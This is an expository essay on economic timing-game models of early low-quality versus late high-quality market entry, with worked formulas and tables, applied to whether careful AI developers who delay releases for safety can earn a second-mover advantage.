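# Early low-quality and late high-quality entry in timing games, and what they imply for careful AI developers

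## Background on quality competition and entry timing

A timing game models rivals who must each decide when to take a one-time step, such as launching a product. Here, two firms work from the same technology, which improves the longer they develop it. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) uses Apple and Samsung as an example. The first company to launch its new phone can build up a loyal customer base, while the second can offer a better phone, with more memory and features, possibly at a lower cost. Each has to weigh these advantages while guessing what the other will do.

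AI developers face a similar choice. A careful developer, one that delays a release to make its system safer or better, gives a rushed competitor time to sell first. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) had described two of those companies competing to look the most careful about safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation it wanted (Quartz, 2026).

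A developer who waits may not lose business, although the discussion so far assumes it does. If it enters later with a better product and earns more than the early entrant, it has a second-mover advantage, and care might pay for itself. Whether this can happen depends on how firms compete when their products differ in quality, and on how they choose their entry dates when each can see what the other does. Economists first studied these two questions separately.

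### How a quality gap softens price competition

Two products are vertically differentiated when they differ in quality and every buyer would choose the better one at the same price. Battery life is a vertical difference because all buyers prefer more of it, but colour is not, because tastes vary. The safety of an AI system counts only if customers would choose the safer system at equal prices, which we can't assume without evidence.

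The standard model comes from *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982). Firms first decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, then set a price. The decisions come in this order because the earlier ones are harder to reverse. A firm can change its price at will, but changing quality requires modifying the production line, and entering requires building a plant. Buyers have the same tastes but different incomes, so richer buyers will pay more for quality. Each buyer buys at most one unit, and production costs nothing.

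Suppose two firms choose the same quality. Buyers then care only about price, each firm undercuts the other, and the price falls to zero. Neither earns anything. A gap in quality breaks this spiral, and a simplified version of the model, which Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, use as their worked example, makes it easy to see by how much. Let each buyer have a number $m$, spread evenly between $a$ and $b$ with $b > 2a$, for what one extra unit of quality is worth to that buyer. A product of quality $x$ at price $p$ gives the buyer a net benefit of $mx - p$. Write $g$ for the quality gap between the two products. The buyer who is indifferent between them has $m = (p_H - p_L)/g$, and everyone with a higher $m$ buys the better one. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, and every buyer buys something, the prices come out as

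$$p_H = \frac{2b-a}{3}\,g, \qquad p_L = \frac{b-2a}{3}\,g,$$

and the profits as

$$\left(\frac{2b-a}{3}\right)^2 g \ \text{ for the better product}, \qquad \left(\frac{b-2a}{3}\right)^2 g \ \text{ for the weaker one.}$$

Both firms' profits grow in proportion to the quality gap. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the better product sells to five buyers in six at five times the price, so its maker earns 25 times as much. The low-quality firm still gains when its rival improves, and its profit doubles if the gap doubles. This is because, when the gap is wide, the high-quality firm earns a lot from buyers who care about quality and would lose much of that revenue if it cut its price to attract the rest. In their own version of the model, Shaked and Sutton prove that both firms' revenues rise as the better product improves.

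This result depends on there being only two firms. It holds when the highest income is between two and four times the lowest, a range in which the market has room for exactly two products. If a third firm enters, competition at the top of the quality range drives every firm's revenue to zero. Most of the literature considers only two firms, so its results may not carry over to AI, where more than two companies compete at the frontier.

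### The high-quality advantage, and what it leaves out

In the Shaked-Sutton market, the better product always earns more. Shaked and Sutton prove this by noting that the high-quality firm could match whatever price the weaker firm charges. Every buyer would then choose the better product, so the high-quality firm would sell more than the weaker firm had been selling at that price. Its best price must earn at least as much.

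The high-quality firm still earns more when a better product costs more to develop, at least if that cost is a one-off sum. Lehmann-Grube (1997), in *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly*, proved this for every convex cost function, meaning any in which each further improvement costs more than the one before. The result holds whether the two firms choose their qualities at the same time or one after the other.

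Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, found that the lower-quality product can earn more when it is cheaper to make per unit and buyers care little about quality compared with the basic benefit that any version gives them. A higher-quality AI model that costs more to run per query could therefore earn less than a plainer one, if its customers would have been content with the plainer one.

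These are one-period models, and the "sequence" in Lehmann-Grube's result is only the order in which firms choose, so the first firm can pick the top quality immediately. Lambertini and Tedeschi (2003), in *Sequential Entry in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, point out that earlier authors had concluded from such models that early entrants supply the better goods, and that this conclusion looks doubtful once calendar time is considered. A better product takes time to develop, and a firm that waits for it forgoes monopoly profits in the meantime. A one-period model cannot capture the trade-off between that loss and the later gain. It can show that two firms will choose different qualities and that the higher-quality firm earns more, but Dutta and colleagues remark that it has "no dynamic story" for how the firms come to occupy those positions.

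### Leader, follower and the value of a date

A timing game models when each firm enters. The leader is the firm that enters first and the follower is the other, whatever their size or quality. Once the leader has entered, the follower no longer has to anticipate a rival's entry, so it picks the date that is best for itself. The profits of both firms therefore depend only on when the leader enters. The leader curve $L(t)$ is the leader's lifetime profit if it enters at date $t$, and the follower curve $F(t)$ is the follower's lifetime profit in the same case. Much of the theory depends on where these two curves cross.

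Lifetime profit here means discounted profit. Firms discount future earnings at a rate $\rho$, so a dollar earned $t$ years from now is worth $e^{-\rho t}$ dollars today. At 10 percent a year, a dollar earned ten years from now is worth about 37 cents today. Discounting makes waiting costly even when a firm loses no customers by it.

The usual way to solve such a game is to find a subgame perfect equilibrium. In an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Subgame perfection also requires each plan to remain the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This rules out empty threats. A firm may announce that it will launch in January no matter what, but if it would rather wait until summer once its rival launches in December, nobody should believe the announcement. The main difference between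 the two classic papers on technology adoption is whether a firm can commit to a launch date in advance.

### Reinganum's staggered adoption

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) considers two identical firms and a new technology that lowers production costs. Adopting early takes profit from the other firm, but adopting late is cheaper. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this literature, describes the model using four rates of profit. Before either firm adopts, each earns $\Pi_0$ a year. When only one firm has adopted, it earns $\Pi_L$ and its rival earns $\Pi_F$. Once both have adopted, each earns $\Pi_2$. Reinganum assumes that $\Pi_L > \Pi_2 > \Pi_0 > \Pi_F > 0$, and that adopting first raises a firm's profit by more than adopting second, so that $\Pi_L - \Pi_0 > \Pi_2 - \Pi_F$. The cost $k(t)$ of adopting at date $t$ falls over time, quickly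 at first and then more slowly.

If the leader adopts at $T_1$ and the follower at $T_2$, the leader's lifetime profit is

$$\int_0^{T_1}\Pi_0 e^{-\rho t}dt+\int_{T_1}^{T_2}\Pi_L e^{-\rho t}dt+\int_{T_2}^{\infty}\Pi_2 e^{-\rho t}dt-k(T_1)e^{-\rho T_1}.$$

The follower's is the same with $\Pi_F$ in the middle term and the adoption cost falling at $T_2$. Each firm does best to adopt when the profit it loses by waiting a moment longer just equals what the wait would save, namely the interest on the adoption cost plus the fall in that cost:

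$$\Pi_L-\Pi_0=\rho k(T_1)-k'(T_1), \qquad \Pi_2-\Pi_F=\rho k(T_2)-k'(T_2).$$

The saving on the right shrinks over time, so the first adopter, which has more to gain, adopts earlier than the second. Two identical firms therefore adopt at different times. Reinganum (1981) showed in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* that the same staggering occurs with many firms, for purely strategic reasons.

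As an invented example, let $\rho$ be 10 percent a year, let the adoption cost be $100e^{-0.1t}$ after $t$ years, and let the yearly profits be $\Pi_0 = 4$, $\Pi_L = 9$, $\Pi_F = 3$ and $\Pi_2 = 5$. The leader then adopts after 13.9 years and the follower after 23.0 years. The leader's lifetime profit is 42.3 and the follower's is 38.5.

The follower accepts this because both firms in Reinganum's model commit to their adoption dates at the start. If the follower planned to adopt first, its rival would still adopt in year 13.9, so the follower would pay a higher adoption cost for only a short time as the only adopter. It would earn at most 36.3, less than it earns by waiting.

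### The rush to be first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, took the commitment away. Their firms see each other's moves at once and can revise their plans at any time, and the leader's advantage does not survive. With the numbers above, the two curves take these values:

| Year in which the first firm adopts | Leader's profit $L$ | Follower's profit $F$ |
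|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 6.9 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 40.9 | 37.3 |
| 13.9 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| 23.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The argument, which Hoppe sets out in general form, works backwards from the leader's favourite date.

1. Once one firm has adopted, the other does best to wait until year 23, however early the first one moved. (After year 23 it would follow immediately.)
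2. Both firms would most like to lead in year 13.9. Suppose one of them, firm A, plans to do so, which leaves firm B with the follower's 38.5.
3. B can adopt a week before A and collect almost 42.3. Firm A's plan to adopt in year 13.9 was sensible only so long as A was going to be first. Now that B has overtaken it, A would rather wait until year 23, and B has nine years alone with the technology.
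4. A can foresee this, so it plans to move a little before B. B can foresee that too. Each firm has a reason to undercut the other's date for as long as leading pays more than following.
5. The undercutting stops at year 6.9, where the two curves meet. Any earlier, and a firm would prefer to let the other go first.

In equilibrium, one firm adopts in year 6.9 and the other in year 23.0. Each firm is equally likely to be the leader, and both earn 36.0. Economists call this a preemption equilibrium, and they call the equalizing of the two profits rent equalization. Competition to be first eliminates all of the leader's advantage. It also hurts the follower, which now spends about sixteen years at a disadvantage instead of nine. Both firms therefore earn less than the losing firm did when they could commit.

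The two firms would do better to wait until year 30 and adopt together, which would earn each of them 40.3. With these numbers, waiting together is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 42.3 by adopting alone in year 13.9. But Fudenberg and Tirole showed that when the gain from adopting first is small enough, waiting together is also an equilibrium, so the firms need no agreement to sustain it. They also found that preemption need not equalize profits when there are more than two firms.

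Fudenberg and Tirole's game, with its pressure to undercut a rival's launch date, seems a better starting point for the AI industry than Reinganum's. Releases are immediately public, so rivals can respond to them, and no developer can bind itself to a launch date that it would regret once a rival had moved. Preparations are harder to see. Anthropic observed, in the statement that Quartz reported, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Smirnov and Wait note that when firms cannot observe each other's actions, the effect is the same as if they had committed to their plans at the start, so hidden preparation moves the AI case some way back towards Reinganum's game.

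However, the product never improves in either paper's model. Waiting makes the new technology cheaper to adopt, but the firm that adopts in year 23 gets the same technology as the firm that adopted in year 7, and once both have it, each earns $\Pi_2$ a year. With no quality gap, neither firm can earn the profits that such a gap brings in the Shaked-Sutton market. Dutta and colleagues pointed out that the adoption literature commonly assumes a technology arrives ready for sale and nobody develops it further. They instead modeled a technology whose quality rises for as long as a firm keeps working on it, and found that the rush to be first was only one of two possible outcomes. In the other, which they named the maturation equilibrium, the firm that enters later earns more.

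## The 1995 model in which the later, better entrant earns more

Dutta and colleagues circulated their model in 1993 and published it in a journal in December 1995. It starts just after a research breakthrough, when two firms both have a new technology that works but could be much better. The technology's quality rises at the same constant rate for both firms, perhaps because a public laboratory is improving it for everyone, or because the firms are working privately at the same pace. Dutta and colleagues choose units so that quality rises by one a year and is always the same number as the date. A firm that enters in year 7 therefore sells a product of quality 7.

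Each firm enters only once and sells the same product from then on. It earns nothing before it enters. Development takes time but costs no money, so a firm that waits gives up only the profit it could have earned in the meantime.

While the leader has the market to itself, it earns $R(x)$ a year, and a better product earns more. Once both firms are in, each firm's yearly profit depends only on the gap $g$ between the two qualities. The better product earns $r(g)$ and the weaker one $r(-g)$. This is the model's main simplification, and it means that a ten-point lead is worth as much over a rival of quality 5 as over a rival of quality 50. Dutta and colleagues assume that $r(g)$ rises with the gap. They leave open whether the weaker firm gains or loses when the gap widens, though it gains in the Shaked-Sutton market.

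To break ties, Dutta and colleagues assume that when both firms try to enter at once, only one of them, chosen at random, gets in. The other can still enter at any later time. They suggest that a patent office might pick one of two applications at random, or that launches might take an unpredictable amount of time, so that one firm enters first even if both decide at the same moment.

Another technical problem is that time in the model is continuous, so a firm cannot plan to enter "the instant after" its rival fails to, because there is no such instant. To check that this does not undermine their results, Dutta and colleagues rewrote the game with separate periods. As the periods get shorter, the outcomes approach those of the continuous version.

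### How long the follower waits

Suppose the leader has just entered with quality $x$. If the other firm develops for another $g$ years, it enters with a quality lead of $g$ and earns $r(g)$ a year from then on.

Dutta and colleagues multiply every lifetime profit by $\rho$, so that an income of one dollar a year for ever, starting today, counts as 1. On that scale, the follower's profit as seen from the leader's launch date is

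$$e^{-\rho g}\,r(g).$$

A longer wait raises $r(g)$ but pushes all of it further into the future. The best lag, $g^*$, is the one at which

$$\frac{r'(g^*)}{r(g^*)}=\rho.$$

The follower keeps developing as long as another year of work would raise its yearly profit by a larger percentage than the discount rate. Dutta and colleagues assume that $e^{-\rho g}r(g)$ has a single peak, so only one lag $g$ maximizes it.

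The follower enters $g^*$ years after the leader, whether the leader enters in year 2 or year 20. This lag doesn't depend on $x$ because only the gap affects the follower's profit. If profit is proportional to the gap, as it is in the Shaked-Sutton market, one more year of work raises profit by the fraction $1/g$. The best lag is $g^*=1/\rho$, where this gain equals the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is ten years.

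Ten years is a very long time in AI, where leads usually last months. To get a six-month lag from the same formula, firms would have to discount at 200 percent a year, which makes a dollar next year worth 14 cents today. That rate might not be absurd if products go out of date within a year or two, since the model leaves out obsolescence and a high $\rho$ could stand in for it. But needing a rate this high is a reason not to take the example's dates literally.

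### The two curves and the test

With the follower's lag settled, the follower curve is

$$F(x)=e^{-\rho x}\,e^{-\rho g^*}r(g^*).$$

This curve always slopes downwards. A later first entry gives the follower the same lead and the same yearly profit, only later.

The leader has two sources of income. It is a monopolist for $g^*$ years, and after that it sells the weaker of two products:

$$L(x)=e^{-\rho x}\Big[(1-e^{-\rho g^*})\,R(x)+e^{-\rho g^*}r(-g^*)\Big].$$

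$L$ may rise at first, because each extra year of development adds more to the monopoly income than the delay costs. Eventually the delay costs more, and $L$ falls. The quality at which $L$ peaks, $x_M$, gives the date a firm would choose if it knew it would enter first whatever date it chose.

Dividing $L$ by $F$ cancels the discount factor $e^{-\rho x}$ and leaves an expression in which only $R(x)$ changes with $x$. Since $R(x)$ rises, leading becomes more attractive relative to following as $x$ increases. $L$ and $F$ can therefore cross at most once, at a quality we call $x^\dagger$. A firm would rather follow below $x^\dagger$ and lead above it.

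What happens depends on whether the crossing comes before or after the leader's peak:

- If $x^\dagger<x_M$, the outcome is a preemption equilibrium. Both firms try to enter at $x^\dagger$, chance picks one, and the other follows $g^*$ years later.
- If $x^\dagger\ge x_M$, the outcome is a maturation equilibrium. One firm enters at $x_M$, unhurried, and the other follows $g^*$ years later.

The curves do not always cross. If leading always pays more, both firms try to enter on the first day. If following always pays more, one firm leads at $x_M$, as in the maturation equilibrium.

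The test also shows why Fudenberg and Tirole's firms rushed. Dutta and colleagues point out that if a technology never improves and never gets cheaper to adopt, the follower gains nothing by waiting. Its best lag and $x^\dagger$ are then both zero, so a rush is the only possible outcome.

### Why neither firm breaks ranks

In the maturation case, firm A plans to enter when quality reaches $x_M$, or immediately if that date has passed. Firm B plans to stay out until $x^\dagger$ and try to enter from then on. Whichever firm is second follows $g^*$ years after the first.

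Firm A has no reason to change its plan. It knows that B will not enter before $x^\dagger$, so it can choose any earlier date, and $x_M$ is the best of them. Firm B could enter before A, but it would then earn less than $L(x_M)$, which is itself less than the $F(x_M)$ it expects from waiting. If neither firm had entered by $x^\dagger$, both would prefer leading from then on, so both would try to enter. At that point, even a lottery between leading and following is better than following for certain.

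The proof that no other outcome is possible uses backward induction. It rules out any plan in which A is due to enter at some date between $x_M$ and $x^\dagger$ and B is due to enter a little later if A hasn't. Such a plan might seem plausible because both firms would rather follow during this interval.

1. Just before B's date, A does better to hold off, because B is about to enter and following pays more than leading.
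2. Firm B can foresee that A will hold off. Since $L$ is falling, B gains nothing by dragging its feet, and it should enter somewhat earlier than planned.
3. That gives A a reason to hold off somewhat earlier too, which brings B's date forward again.
4. After a finite number of such steps, the argument reaches A's own date, where A should now hold off as well. So A was never going to enter then.

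The same firm must therefore be the designated leader throughout the interval. Either firm could have that role, so there are two equilibria of this kind.

Firm A earns less than B and would happily change places, but it can only become the follower if B leads. If A lets $x_M$ go by, B still stays out until $x^\dagger$, so A only misses its own best date. As Dutta and colleagues write, "a first entrant cannot after all unilaterally decide to be the follower." The leader can never earn more than the follower in equilibrium, because a firm that envies the leader can always enter a moment earlier. The follower can earn more, since a firm that envies it has no comparable move.

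In the preemption case, entering before $x^\dagger$ is a mistake for either firm, because $L$ is still rising and the follower earns more. The first entry can't come after $x^\dagger$, because each firm would try to enter just before the other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's game. Both firms therefore earn the same, and less than the leader would have earned at $x_M$. In the maturation equilibrium, the leader keeps all of its monopoly profit, and the follower still earns more.

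Smirnov and Wait later found a rule that covers both cases. If following is at least as good as leading on the first day and $F$ never rises, the first entry comes at the earliest date where the lower of the two curves is highest.

### A worked example

Dutta and colleagues use the market from the background section, with its duopoly profits and its tastes spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, to show what determines which of the two outcomes occurs. A monopolist with a product of quality $x$ charges $bx/2$, sells only to buyers whose taste is above $b/2$, and earns $b^2x/4$.

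Because duopoly profits are proportional to the gap, the follower's lag is $1/\rho$. Putting this into the two formulas gives

$$L(x)=(Ax+B)\,e^{-\rho x},\qquad F(x)=C\,e^{-\rho x},$$

where

$$A=\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\frac{b^2}{4},\qquad B=\frac{1}{\rho e}\Big(\frac{b-2a}{3}\Big)^2,\qquad C=\frac{1}{\rho e}\Big(\frac{2b-a}{3}\Big)^2.$$

Here $A$ comes from the leader's monopoly years, $B$ from its later years with the weaker product, and $C$ from the follower's years with the better one. The leader curve peaks at $x_M=1/\rho-B/A$, and the curves cross at $x^\dagger=(C-B)/A$. The condition for maturation, $x^\dagger\ge x_M$, then becomes

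$$C\ge\frac{A}{\rho}.$$

$B$ has dropped out. A leader that earns more in its later years wants to enter earlier, but it also becomes willing to lead earlier, and the two effects cancel. All that matters is how the follower's income compares with the monopolist's. Written out, the condition is

$$\Big(\frac{2b-a}{3}\Big)^2\ge(e-1)\,\frac{b^2}{4}.$$

So a point of quality lead must earn the follower at least 1.72 times what a point of quality earns a monopolist. Solving for the spread of tastes gives

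$$\frac ab\le 2-\frac32\sqrt{e-1}\approx0.034.$$

Dutta and colleagues report that the outcome depends only on whether $a/b$ is above or below a fixed positive number, and this is that number. The discount rate doesn't affect it. Maturation requires a buyer who cares only about a thirtieth as much about quality as the keenest buyer does, which they summarize as a need for sufficiently diverse tastes.

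The table uses $b=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ and compares a market where tastes range down to zero with one where the lowest taste is 0.25.

| Quality at first entry | $L$, tastes 0 to 1 | $F$, tastes 0 to 1 | $L$, tastes 0.25 to 1 | $F$, tastes 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.727 | 0.992 | 0.541 | 0.759 |
| 7.27 | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 7.41 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.607 | 0.596 |
| 7.76 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.611 | 0.576 |
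| 9.35 | 0.741 | 0.642 | 0.620 | 0.491 |
| 12 | 0.694 | 0.492 | 0.602 | 0.377 |

When tastes run from 0 to 1, the leader's best quality is 7.41 and the curves don't cross until 7.76, so the outcome is maturation. The leader enters at 7.41 and earns 1.85 a year for ten years. The follower enters at 17.41 and earns 4.44 a year, while the leader's income drops to 1.11 a year. The leader's lifetime payoff is 0.753 and the follower's is 0.779.

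When tastes range from 0.25 to 1, a leader would like to wait until 9.35, but the curves cross at 7.27. Both firms try to enter then, about two years earlier than a leader would like, and each earns 0.605.

A follower with the best product on the market still needs customers who hardly care about quality, because they keep the leader's price up. A leader with many such customers earns more by charging them a decent price than by cutting its price to compete for the demanding ones, and this lets the follower charge more as well. With $a=0$ the follower's price is 0.67 for each point of its quality lead, and with $a=0.25$ it is 0.58. The monopoly years are unaffected, because a monopolist doesn't sell to the bottom half of the market anyway. Extra diversity at the bottom therefore makes following more attractive without making the monopoly more valuable.

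It also makes the leader enter sooner, at 7.41 instead of 9.35. A firm that expects a good income even after a better product arrives loses more by delaying entry.

### How much the follower gains

In the example, the follower's lifetime profit exceeds the leader's by 3.5 percent. That is the most it can ever be. In any maturation equilibrium in this market, the ratio of the two profits is

$$\frac{F(x_M)}{L(x_M)}=\frac{4\,(2-a/b)^2}{9\,(e-1)},$$

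which is largest when $a=0$ and doesn't depend on $b$ or $\rho$. The follower's product earns four times as much a year as the leader's once both are on sale, but ten years of discounting, and ten years of monopoly for the leader, use up nearly all of the difference.

This gain is so small that a 4 percent cut in the follower's income would bring $C$ below $A/\rho$, and the two firms would rush. Lock-in could cause such a cut if a few of the customers who would have switched to the better product stayed with the first one. Dutta and colleagues list lock-in, slow imitation and insufficiently diverse tastes as causes of a rush.

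The leader's part in the equilibrium is also fragile. Suppose firm A, which is meant to enter at 7.41, holds out until 7.76 to see whether B enters first. If B doesn't, A's profit falls from 0.7530 to 0.7525. If B enters straight away, A's profit rises to 0.779. Holding out is worthwhile if A thinks there is even a 2 percent chance of this. The equilibrium therefore requires A to be practically certain that B will never enter first, and it's hard to see how two identical firms would get that certainty.

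This example offers very little to a careful AI developer hoping to be the follower. To earn 3.5 percent more than the rushed developer, it would need a market with an extremely wide range of tastes, a rival that has accepted going first, and almost no disadvantage from being late. These figures come from one particular market, though, and the general model sets no limit on the follower's gain, which depends on how $r(g)$ compares with $R(x)$. The example does show that the later entrant can earn more even though the early one has a long monopoly and nobody commits to anything. But this result holds only if the example's assumptions about buyers are right, and there is a problem with them.

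### Buyers who can't refuse

The duopoly formulas in the example assume that every buyer purchases one of the two products, but the leader's customers would all be better off buying nothing. With tastes from 0 to 1, the leader's product has quality 7.41 and costs 3.33 once the follower has entered. Its customers are the buyers with tastes below one third, and even the keenest of them values the product at only 7.41 × 1/3, or 2.47.

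The assumption that every buyer purchases applies only when there are two sellers. During the monopoly years, half of the buyers stay away because the price is too high, and the formula $b^2x/4$ accounts for this. Once the follower enters, they all have to buy something, so the follower can earn 1.72 times as much per point of its quality lead as a monopolist earns per point of quality. A firm with a competitor should not normally do better than a firm without one.

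Different numbers do not help. The least interested buyer purchases willingly only if the leader's product is worth at least its price to that buyer, so $ax_M\ge(b-2a)/(3\rho)$. Since $x_M$ is never more than $1/\rho$, $a$ must be at least $0.2b$, but maturation requires $a$ to be at most $0.034b$. The market with tastes from 0.25 to 1 meets the first condition, since its least interested buyer values the leader's product at 1.82 and pays 1.67, but both firms rush in that market.

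*Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (1996) explains how demand depends on whether everyone buys. If everyone does, a firm that raises its price can lose customers only to its rival. If some buyers stay out, the maker of the weaker product can also lose customers who stop buying altogether, so it has to charge less, which lowers the better product's price too.

Economists sometimes justify assuming that everyone buys, as Kuhn notes, by supposing that having any version of the product brings a large basic benefit. This benefit has no effect on prices or profits when everyone buys from one of two firms, but the leader in the 1995 model starts out as a monopolist and can charge for it. With tastes from 0 to 1, the basic benefit would have to be at least 3.33 for the last consumer to buy after the follower enters. A monopolist could then collect revenue at a rate of 3.33 a year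 on the first day, even with a product of zero quality. Leading on that day would be worth 2.52 and following 1.64, and leading would remain worth more at every later date, so both firms would rush to enter immediately.

### When both quality levels matter

If buyers are free to refuse, then profits no longer depend only on the gap. A buyer who is deciding whether to purchase at all cares how good the weaker product is, and not only how far behind it is. Lambertini and Tedeschi give the profits for this case. Let $k$ be the leader's quality divided by the follower's, so that $k$ is close to 1 when the products are nearly as good as each other. As long as some buyers stay out, the yearly profits are

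$$\frac{4b^2}{(4-k)^2}\,g\ \text{ for the better product},\qquad \frac{k\,b^2}{(4-k)^2}\,g\ \text{ for the weaker one.}$$

The better product earns between $b^2/4$ and $4b^2/9$ for each point of its quality lead. The worked example with $a=0$ uses $4b^2/9$, the top of this range, which the better product could reach only if the two products were almost identical.

Dutta and colleagues knew that the gap-only assumption was restrictive and discussed dropping it. The follower's best lag would then depend on the leader's quality, and in general little can be said about how. They argue that the proofs require only that $F$ slopes downwards and $L$ has a single peak. Some profit functions that depend on both qualities still produce curves with these shapes, and the results hold exactly for those functions.

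For curves with other shapes, the 1995 paper relies on a more general theory from Dutta and Rustichini (1993), *A Theory of Stopping Time Games with Applications to Product Innovations*. It covers games in which either of two players can stop a process that may move at random, and the payoffs to the player who stops it and to the other player can be almost any continuous functions. Dutta and Rustichini looked at equilibria in which one player waits until the point where leading becomes as good as following. The other player then only has to choose the best time to stop, no later than that point, as though it were alone. The outcome is preemption if the best time is that point itself, and maturation if it is earlier. There may be several maturation equilibria, but in a game like the adoption game these are the only two kinds of outcome.

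The theory guarantees that the firms will either rush or mature, but it doesn't guarantee that they will mature in any particular market, and in this one they rush. With $b=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and tastes running down to zero, Lambertini and Tedeschi's profit formulas imply that the leader and follower earn the same if the leader enters at a quality of about 7.1, while the leader's profit peaks at about 9.6. Both firms try to enter at 7.1. The firm that loses the race follows at 15.7, and each earns 0.57. If a leader could wait until 9.6 without the other firm entering first, it would earn 0.59 and its follower only 0.46.

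Once buyers can refuse to buy, the advantage therefore shifts to the first entrant, because its temporary monopoly is worth more than the later entrant's better product. Hoppe reports that she and Lehmann-Grube proved that, with tastes spread evenly as in the example, the game is always a race to be first when buyers can refuse and quality improves at no cost.

The logic of the 1995 model is sound, and it shows how a follower can earn more in equilibrium without any firm having to commit to an entry date. But in the market that Dutta and colleagues chose to illustrate it, the follower earns more only if customers have to buy products they don't want. The second-mover advantage therefore needs another basis. *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube, 2001) provides one by dropping the assumption that development is free. When improving quality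 takes time and costs enough money, the race turns into a waiting game.

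## How development costs decide between a rush and a wait

The second-mover advantage in the 1995 model disappeared when buyers could refuse to buy. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube keep that market and change only the cost of development. According to Hoppe's survey, a firm still developing at quality $x$ spends $\lambda x$ a year, so each further year costs more than the last. The spending stops when the firm enters.

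Let $x$ be the quality at which the leader enters and $y$ the quality at which the follower then does best to enter. As before, quality and date are the same number. Let $R_M$ be the monopolist's yearly revenue, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the yearly revenues of the leader and the follower once both are selling. The two curves are then

$$L(x)=\int_x^{y}e^{-\rho t}R_M(x)\,dt+\int_{y}^{\infty}e^{-\rho t}R_1(x,y)\,dt-\int_0^{x}e^{-\rho t}\lambda t\,dt,$$

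$$F(x)=\int_{y}^{\infty}e^{-\rho t}R_2(x,y)\,dt-\int_0^{y}e^{-\rho t}\lambda t\,dt.$$

The last term in each line is new. It also changes how long the follower waits. Another year of development raises its revenue in every later year, but it now costs a year's sales and a year's development bill. The follower enters when the two sides balance:

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\partial R_2}{\partial y}=R_2+\lambda y.$$

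When the development cost $\lambda$ is low, both firms race to be first and earn equal profits, but when it is high, the outcome is a maturation equilibrium. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube proved that the race eventually gives way to this equilibrium as $\lambda$ grows without limit, and in a companion paper they found numerically that the outcome switches only once.

When tastes run from 0 to 1, the switch from rushing to waiting comes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.06, according to the formulas. A monopolist in this market earns $0.25x$ a year, so waiting becomes worthwhile when a year of development costs about a quarter of what a monopolist would earn in a year from the current product. The discount rate doesn't affect this threshold, because changing it only rescales time. The table shows results on either side of the threshold when $\rho=0.1$, with profits again multiplied by $\rho$.

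| Development cost $\lambda$ | Quality of first entrant | Quality of second entrant | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

### Why expensive development favours the follower

A higher development cost helps the follower, even though the follower does more development. At $\lambda=0.5$, the follower spends almost eight times as much on development as the leader does. This spending takes up more than half of the follower's revenue, but the follower still earns three and a half times as much as the leader.

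This happens because expensive development shortens the leader's monopoly. When development is free, the follower keeps working for 8.6 years after the leader's launch. At $\lambda=0.5$, it stops after 2.5 years. Once the monopoly ends, the leader has the weaker product for good, so with a shorter monopoly it spends more of its lifetime earning less than its rival. In the extreme case, the monopoly is so brief that the game is almost the one-period contest, where Lehmann-Grube had already proved that the better product earns more.

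According to Hoppe, being first is worth more if improving the product mostly takes time, and being better is worth more if it mostly takes money.

The follower's advantage is also larger. At $\lambda=0.1$ the follower earns 19 percent more than the leader, compared with at most 3.5 percent in the 1995 example, even though buyers can now refuse to buy. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube found that the advantage grows as development gets more expensive, and the ratio of the two profits in the table also rises.

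The follower's profit still falls from 0.57 to 0.24 as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and it gains only relative to the leader, whose profit falls faster. The quality of the follower's product also falls, from 15.7 when development is free to 10.2 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.7 at $\lambda=0.5$. So a "waiting game" doesn't have to involve a long wait or a very mature product. High development costs may therefore not lead to more careful AI, because the same costs that protect the follower from a rush also give it a reason to stop work sooner.

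In this model both firms pay the same $\lambda$. Computing bills and researchers' salaries might fit, since a rushed developer also pays them for as long as it keeps developing. But a safety test that only the careful developer runs would simply lower that developer's profit.

### Finding the first entry date from the lower curve

The 1995 test relies on the leader's profit curve having a single peak, but development costs can produce a second one. For instance, if development is very expensive, a leader that enters late enough may be so far ahead that its rival gives up, and the leader's profit rises again.

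In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) offered a method that also works for leader curves with several peaks. Under this method, the first entry comes at the earliest date where the lower of the two curves is highest. Smirnov and Wait later restated this rule.

Here is the method applied to free development and to $\lambda=0.1$:

| Quality at first entry | $L$, free | $F$, free | Lower, free | $L$, $\lambda=0.1$ | $F$, $\lambda=0.1$ | Lower, $\lambda=0.1$ |
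|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
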